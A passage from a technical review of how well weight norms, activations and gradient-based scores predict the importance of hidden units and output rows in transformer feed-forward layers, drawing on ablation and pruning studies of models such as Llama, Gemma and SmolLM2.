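| Path-magnitude of a unit in one layer | same | fold first | common factor |
| Norm after balancing | same | fold first | common factor |
| ‖Uₖ‖ for an output row | same | fold first | common factor |
| q₁ for an output row | same | fold first | same |
| Activation size or variance alone | changes | same | same |
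| Activation size times down-column norm | same | same | common factor |
| Activation ratio of an output row | same | same | same |
| Weights that Wanda deletes | same | same | same |
| Weight times gradient | same | same | same |
| Optimal Brain Damage, exact | same | same | same |
| Ablation | same | same | same |
| Entropy of the down column | same | same | same |
| Vocabulary kurtosis of the down column | same | fold first | same |

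For vocabulary kurtosis, the gain to fold is the final one, which multiplies the channels just before the model scores the tokens.

### Two units in opposite orders

Passing these checks doesn't make two measures agree. Consider two hidden units in a ReLU layer:

| | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of up row and down column | 5 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Value on real text | 5 on one token in 10,000, otherwise 0 | 1 on every token |
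| Norm product | 10 | 1 |
| Typical activation size times down-column norm | 0.1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of activation times down-column norm | 0.1 | 0 |

P ranks first by norm product, but Q ranks first by typical contribution. If you replace the typical size with the standard deviation, P ranks first again, because Q always writes the same vector and so has a standard deviation of zero. Adding that vector to the layer's output bias could replace Q.

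Removing Q without that replacement changes the layer's output on every token. Removing P changes the output on only one token in 10,000, but may ruin the prediction there. Rescaling can't change any of the scores in the table, so the symmetry gives no reason to prefer one ranking over the other.

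## Do these measures predict what happens when weights are removed?

To choose between the measures that rescaling leaves unchanged, researchers have to remove weights and see how much the loss rises. In the largest test on output rows, Tzanakakis and colleagues used 22 models with gated feed-forward layers. Ten generate text, six fill in masked words, four generate DNA sequences and two fill in masked DNA.

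### One output row from each of 22 models

In each model, Tzanakakis and colleagues picked one output row by its activations before they measured any damage. In 16 models they used the activation ratio, which compares a row's largest output on a sample text with the median for its layer. The other six rows came from earlier searches. Three of these, in Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B, contain a "super weight", Apple researchers' term for a single weight with a disproportionate effect on the model.

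They compared the chosen row with five random rows from the same layer and with the five other rows with the largest operator norm. The operator norm of output row k is ‖Uₖ‖, the size of the matrix that combines the row's weights with the gate and up rows of all the hidden units. They halved each row and then set it to zero, one row at a time, and recorded the percentage change in the loss. The table gives the median for each group of five rows.

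| | Row halved | Row removed |
|---|---|---|
| Median rise in loss from the largest-norm rows | 0.035% | 0.110% |
| Models in which the chosen row did more damage than the random rows | 18 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Models in which the chosen row did more damage than the largest-norm rows | 20 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

Removing the chosen row changed the loss by between −0.79% and +698.87%. A rise of 700% would take a loss of 2.5 nats to 20, which is far worse than guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (10.8 nats). But in the median model, removing the chosen row raised the loss by only 0.88 percentage points more than removing random rows did. The stated range is inconsistent with the paper's methods section, which reports that removing the chosen row from DNABERT-2 lowered the loss by 13.2%.

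Once you know which layer to look in, the operator norm nearly always ranks the same row first as the activations do. In 21 of the 22 models Tzanakakis and colleagues studied, the row chosen by its activations had the largest operator norm in its layer. This partly contradicts their conclusion that ranking rows by the size of their weights doesn't recover the rows that matter. They set the chosen row aside before picking the five with the largest norms, so the comparison rows were usually second to sixth in the ranking, with norms typically about a fifth of the chosen row's.

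The operator norm is much worse at predicting how much damage removing a row will do. Tzanakakis and colleagues divided each chosen row's operator norm by the median for its layer and compared the result with the damage from removing the row. The rank correlation was 0.441 across all 22 models, but −0.042 among the ten text generators. With only ten models, the result for text generators is compatible with any true correlation between about −0.65 and 0.6. The correlation across all 22 is barely significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers tested several correlations without correcting for the number of tests. Both correlations are also across models, so they don't show how well the norm ranks rows within a layer.

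The shape of the matrix predicted the damage no better than its size did. The share of the matrix in its strongest direction, q₁, had a correlation of 0.074 with the damage. In all 22 models, the chosen row had a higher q₁ than all five random rows, but in 7 of them at least one of the largest-norm rows had a higher q₁ than the chosen row.

The rescaling symmetry can't explain why the operator norm predicts damage so poorly, because moving scale between up rows and down columns doesn't change that norm. The formula leaves out the gain of the normalization layer before the gate and up rows. Including that gain might change some rankings, but nobody has shown that it would improve the predictions.

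### Two rows that cancel

Tzanakakis and colleagues removed 36 output rows, one at a time, from layer 7 of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. The rows covered the whole range of activation ratios. Among the 15 rows with a ratio of at least 5, removing a row with a higher ratio tended to do more damage (a rank correlation of 0.975). Removing any of the other 21 rows did almost no damage, and their ratios did not predict how much. The pattern was similar but weaker in GENERator, a DNA model, with a correlation of 0.639 above the threshold. The researchers had fixed the threshold beforehand, but they decided to split the rows this way after seeing the results.

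Two rows in the SmolLM2 layer turned out to be critical, and a third had a strange effect on one of them:

| Rows removed | Rise in loss | Sum of the separate rises |
|---|---|---|
| 227 | 698.9% | |
| 161 | 287.2% | |
| 749 | 2.2% | |
| 227 and 161 | 866.6% | 986.1% |
| 227 and 749 | 772.9% | 701.1% |
| 161 and 749 | 2.1% | 289.4% |

Removing row 161 alone ruins the model, but removing row 749 as well reverses nearly all the damage. The model therefore needs row 161 only while row 749 is present. A mistake in restoring the weights could produce the same pattern, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with separate code and got the same numbers.

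The researchers don't know why rows 161 and 749 cancel. The rows point in unusually similar directions, so they aren't simply producing opposite outputs. The operator norm and the activation ratio both rank the two rows in the wrong order. Removing row 749 alone does less than a hundredth of the damage that removing row 161 alone does, yet row 749 has about three times the norm and an activation ratio of 359, compared with 64 for row 161.

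A single number per row can't fully describe this layer, because the damage from removing row 161 is either 287% or almost nothing, depending on whether row 749 is still there.

### Removing hidden units by the size of their weights

*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* tested four scores for whole hidden units by removing the lowest-scoring 10% of units from every layer of Llama-3.2-1B, without retraining. It measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

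| Score | Formula | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | | 11.96 | 5.42 |
| Peak-to-peak | range of g + range of u | 18.37 | 17.89 |
| Variance | variance of g + variance of u | 58.03 | 407.21 |
| Euclidean norm | ‖g‖ + ‖u‖ | too large to compute | 551.10 |
| Product of L1 norms | ‖g‖₁‖u‖₁ | too large to compute | 1,522.95 |

The norm product in the last row covers only the gate row and the up row, so its result doesn't show that a product including the down column would fail. None of the four scores includes the down column, and rescaling can change all of them. The experiment therefore shows that the norms of the input weights are a poor guide to which units to remove, but it doesn't test whether an invariant score would do better. It also has no random baseline.

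Stahlberg and Kumar did include one. They removed a quarter of the hidden units from Gemma-2B and averaged the model's scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Units removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.17 |
| Highest entropy of the down column | 44.96 |
| Random | 38.81 |
| Smallest norm of the down column | 23.40 |

Removing the units with the shortest down columns was much worse than removing units at random. The pruned model answered no questions correctly on two of the tests and scored close to chance on most of the others. Two older methods that build on the same norm did no better.

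Pruning Gemma-2B by down-column norm does much worse than pruning at random, so the rule must be removing critical units more often than chance would. Some of the most important units therefore seem to have short down columns. This fits with Ding's finding that equalizing the norm products did the most damage among the units with the smallest products, although that edit amplified the units instead of removing them. An arbitrary split of scale between up rows and down columns can't easily explain the pruning result, because a random split would leave little information in the down-column norm, and pruning by it should then do about as well as pruning at random.

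The scores that worked best in these two experiments both rank units with uneven weights higher. Low entropy means that a few weights in the down column are much larger than the rest. On the input side, the peak-to-peak range of a row with a given norm also tends to be larger when its weights are uneven. For example, the rows (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) both have norm 2, but their ranges are 2 and 2.83. Perhaps units with a few very large weights read from or write to the channels with unusually large values, but neither paper tests this. Dividing the peak-to-peak range by the row's norm would show how much of the score's success comes from the shape of the row.

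### Half the units of Llama-3.1-8B

Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, compared more rules on a larger model and devised their own score. For each token, they multiply a hidden unit's value by the slope of the loss with respect to that value and square the result, then average over a sample of text. Half that average estimates how much the loss would rise without the unit. As with weight times gradient, rescaling doesn't change this score.

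The scores are extremely uneven. In the median layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of hidden units account for 58.7% of the layer's total. Cherilyn and Safaai call these units supernodes. They then removed half of the model's hidden units by several rules, again without retraining:

| Rule for choosing what to remove | Supernodes removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0% | 6.2 |
| Random | about 50% expected | 17,428.5 |
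| Smallest total weight size | 41.7% | 9,790.2 |
| Wanda, summed over each unit's weights | 24.3% | 989.2 |
| Smallest activations | 19.6% | 65.5 |
| Lowest loss-based score, with supernodes protected | 0% | 55.8 |

Weight size was only slightly better than chance at sparing the supernodes, and the models pruned by weight size and at random were both useless afterwards. Activation size did far better. The methods ranked in the same order in a gentler test, which pruned 30% of the units in Llama-3.1-70B. Perplexity rose from 2.79 to 30.22 with weight size, 8.81 with activation size and 6.23 with the loss-based score.

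Within a layer, the norms were almost unrelated to the loss-based score. The median rank correlation was −0.003 for the norm of the down column, −0.005 for the up row and 0.154 for the gate row, compared with 0.321 for the average squared activation. Cherilyn and Safaai don't report the product of the up and down norms, but since each is almost unrelated to the score, multiplying them is unlikely to help much.

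These correlations are with estimated damage, not measured damage. Cherilyn and Safaai checked that ablating the units with the highest scores tends to do the most damage, but found the effects of single units too noisy for a useful correlation across all units. In a stronger check, they pruned half the units, removing the supernodes first, and perplexity rose to about 812,000.

### How much does invariance help?

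Two results in the Llama-3.1-8B comparison may look odd given rescaling symmetry. Activation size did almost as well as the loss-based score, although rescaling could put the units in any order by activation size. The original Wanda method deletes the same weights in every rescaled version of a layer, yet Wanda did much worse in this comparison.

The adapted version of Wanda loses that protection because it no longer compares weights only within a row. Cherilyn and Safaai had to compare whole units, so they added up the scores of all the weights in each unit's up row, gate row and down column. A longer up row then gives its unit a higher total. The original Wanda, which deletes single weights, gave a perplexity of 9.3 when they removed half of the feed-forward weights. Removing single weights is an easier task than removing whole units, so the difference between the two perplexities doesn't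 measure the damage done by the change in scoring.

Rescaling could make activation size misleading, but activation size can still do well in practice because trained models aren't necessarily scaled in a way that distorts it. If the down-column norms in Llama-3.1-8B differ by only a few percent, as they did in Ding's small models, multiplying each activation by its unit's down-column norm would hardly change the ranking.

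Asiaee compared activation variance with the invariant version of that score by using each to prune image classifiers. In ResNet-56, keeping half of the 64 units before the final layer gave an accuracy of 53.4% with the invariant score and 52.6% with plain variance. Keeping three quarters gave 67.0% with the invariant score and 67.2% with plain variance.

In a second test, Asiaee swapped internal values between images and checked whether the pruned network predicted the same class as the original after the same swap. With three quarters of the units kept in a small image classifier, the two networks agreed 85.8% of the time for the invariant score, 85.0% for plain variance and 72.3% for random selection. The difference between the first two was not significant. But after Asiaee rescaled the units by random factors between 0.01 and 100, the invariant score led by 13 percentage points with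 half the units kept.

Gonon and colleagues found the same pattern with magnitude pruning, which matched their invariant rule until they rescaled the network. An invariant score is a good safeguard when weights have been compressed or otherwise edited, but it may make little difference on unedited trained weights. What a score measures seems to matter more than whether it is invariant.

Retraining can hide even large differences between scores. Asiaee also pruned the last feed-forward layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, and then trained it for ten more epochs. With all six methods, accuracy ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62%. The best single result, 85.30%, came from keeping a random quarter of the layer's units. Random removal had done little damage even before retraining, so many of the layer's units were evidently unnecessary. Success in such a test therefore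 doesn't show that a pruning method can identify important units.

### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons are the best-known case in which a large norm does indicate importance. Stolfo and colleagues looked for them in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, among units with long down columns that had little direct effect on the scores of particular tokens. Because these columns had stayed long despite weight decay, they inferred that the units had some other function.

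They found that about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the token scores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions, so their output does little to favor one token over another. But it lengthens the residual-stream vector, so the final LayerNorm divides the whole vector by a larger number.

Suppose the vector has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to it. The length becomes √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5, so after normalization all the token scores are 20% smaller. The model makes the same prediction with less confidence. If one token led another by 2, it now leads by 1.6, and its probability in a choice between the two falls from 88% to 83%.

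This calculation also shows why the norm has to be large. If the down column were half as long, the unit would add a vector of length 3.75, and the scores would shrink by only about 6%, because a small vector added at right angles barely changes the total length.

To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each unit at its average value and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated this with the LayerNorm scale held fixed. The two results were about the same for 100 random units, but for the six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it.

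Baroni and colleagues also ablated the top three of these units in versions of GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm. In the original model, the ablation changed the entropy of the predictions (a measure of their uncertainty) by more than 3% and the loss by about 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the loss hardly changed. The units' effect depended on a later part of the model, and measuring their norms could not have shown this dependence.

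A large norm isn't a reliable sign of an entropy neuron in other models. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) identified entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B by the directions in which they write, and found that their down columns were shorter than those of other units. Llama-3-8B has gated layers, so only comparing norm products would show whether these units are small overall or just have more of their scale in the up row.

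### What the weights leave out

The norm product limits how large a unit's output can be, but the unit's contribution also depends heavily on how well its rows align with the input. In a model with 4,096 channels, RMSNorm gives the input a length of 64 once the gain is folded into the weights. An up row that points in a random direction then typically produces a value about as large as its norm, while a row that points exactly along the input produces a value 64 times as large. Direction can therefore affect a unit's contribution far more than a difference of a few percent in norm, and a gated unit depends on the directions of two rows.

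The input also varies with the text. Cherilyn and Safaai calculated their scores on Wikipedia articles, web pages, computer code and scientific papers. In each case a few units accounted for much of the total, but any two kinds of text shared only about 11% of their supernodes on average. A score based only on weights gives the same ranking for every kind of text, so it can be badly wrong about which units matter for writing code, even if it is right on average.

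A component may also matter at only one position in each text. In GENERator, removing one output row raised the loss from 6.385 to 8.754. Tzanakakis and colleagues found that the loss still rose to 8.722 when they removed the row's contribution only at the special token that starts each sequence, but was 6.386 when they removed it everywhere else. Norms and average activation can both miss this kind of importance, although a search for the row's largest activation can find it.

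The effect of the vector a unit writes depends on later layers. For example, entropy neurons act through the final LayerNorm. Cherilyn and Safaai found a more general sign of this dependence in Llama-3.1-70B. When they multiplied each unit's value by the slope of the loss on the same token, the top 1% of units held 61.4% of the total. When they averaged the squared values and the squared slopes separately and then multiplied the averages, the share was 32.1%. The most important units tend to produce large values on the tokens where the loss is sensitive to them. A full record of how often each unit fires would not show this, because it doesn't include the slopes.

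They also looked at the units in the next layer that read most heavily from the channels the supernodes write to. Blocking 256 of those channels changed the values of these units about twice as much as those of random units. A supernode's effect therefore depends partly on weights in another layer, which no norm of its own vectors includes.

Finally, other units may be able to do the same job as the one removed. In DNABERT-2, removing one output row raised the loss by 0.022 nats and removing another raised it by 0.006. Removing both raised it by 2.04 nats, about 72 times the sum of the separate increases. Each row would look unimportant in an ablation test that removes one row at a time. A score computed for each row separately could also miss their joint importance, even if it combined weights, activations and gradients.

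How redundant a unit is depends on which other units have already been removed. Cherilyn and Safaai pruned the readers of supernode channels before other units. When they removed half of the model's units, this worked slightly better than using the loss-based score alone, which suggests that the readers partly duplicate one another. When they removed 70%, it worked much worse, with a perplexity of 1,221 compared with 629 for the loss-based score alone. By then, units that had been redundant were necessary. Any fixed ranking of units, including one from careful single ablations, therefore becomes less reliable as pruning continues.

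### Norms as a cheap first filter

Even if all of this is true, norms could still save time. You can calculate a norm from the weight file in seconds, without choosing any text. If the important components usually have large norms, you could shortlist those with the largest norms and run ablations only on them. Norms wouldn't have to predict the amount of damage, as long as the shortlist contained the components that matter.

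For output rows, the census supports this idea. Taking the row with the largest operator norm from each layer of Llama-7B would leave 32 rows to test instead of 131,072. In 21 of the 22 models, such a list would include the row that Tzanakakis and colleagues chose by its activations, which is a strong result for a score that uses no text. However, the list would miss row 161 in SmolLM2, because row 749 in the same layer has a larger norm. It would also contain many rows that are harmless to remove, because most layers may not have a critical row. The evidence is also only for the operator norm, which combines an output row with all the gate and up rows. The plain norm of an output row is easier to calculate, but rescaling can change it, and the census didn't include it.

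For hidden units, the evidence is against using weight size to choose which ones to ablate. Ablating only the half of Llama-3.1-8B's units with the largest weights would miss 41.7% of the supernodes, the units being sought, compared with about 50% for a random half. In Gemma-2B, discarding the quarter of units whose down-projection columns had the smallest norms was worse than discarding a quarter at random.

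A more modest filter would use the norm product only to rule out units that can't produce a large output. This is sound for units whose norm product is close to zero, and long training with a true L2 penalty may produce many of them. But the filter would rule out almost no units in Ding's AdamW models, where the standard deviation of the norm products was only about 7% of the average. A unit two standard deviations below the average still had about 86% of the average norm product.

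Any filter should also beat random selection. Xu (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning*, found that removing random parts of a language model works surprisingly well when the share removed is small. Removing a low-norm unit without harm is therefore weak evidence that the norm measures importance, since most units in the layer may be harmless to remove one at a time.

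Speed is also no longer a good reason to filter hidden units by norm, because the alternatives are now fast enough. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 hidden units, and ablating each one separately would take far too long for most purposes. But Cherilyn and Safaai collected activations for all of them in about 8 minutes on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor. Calculating the loss-based score for every unit took about 15 minutes. Anyone who can run the model on some text can therefore get a better short list of hidden units than their norms provide.
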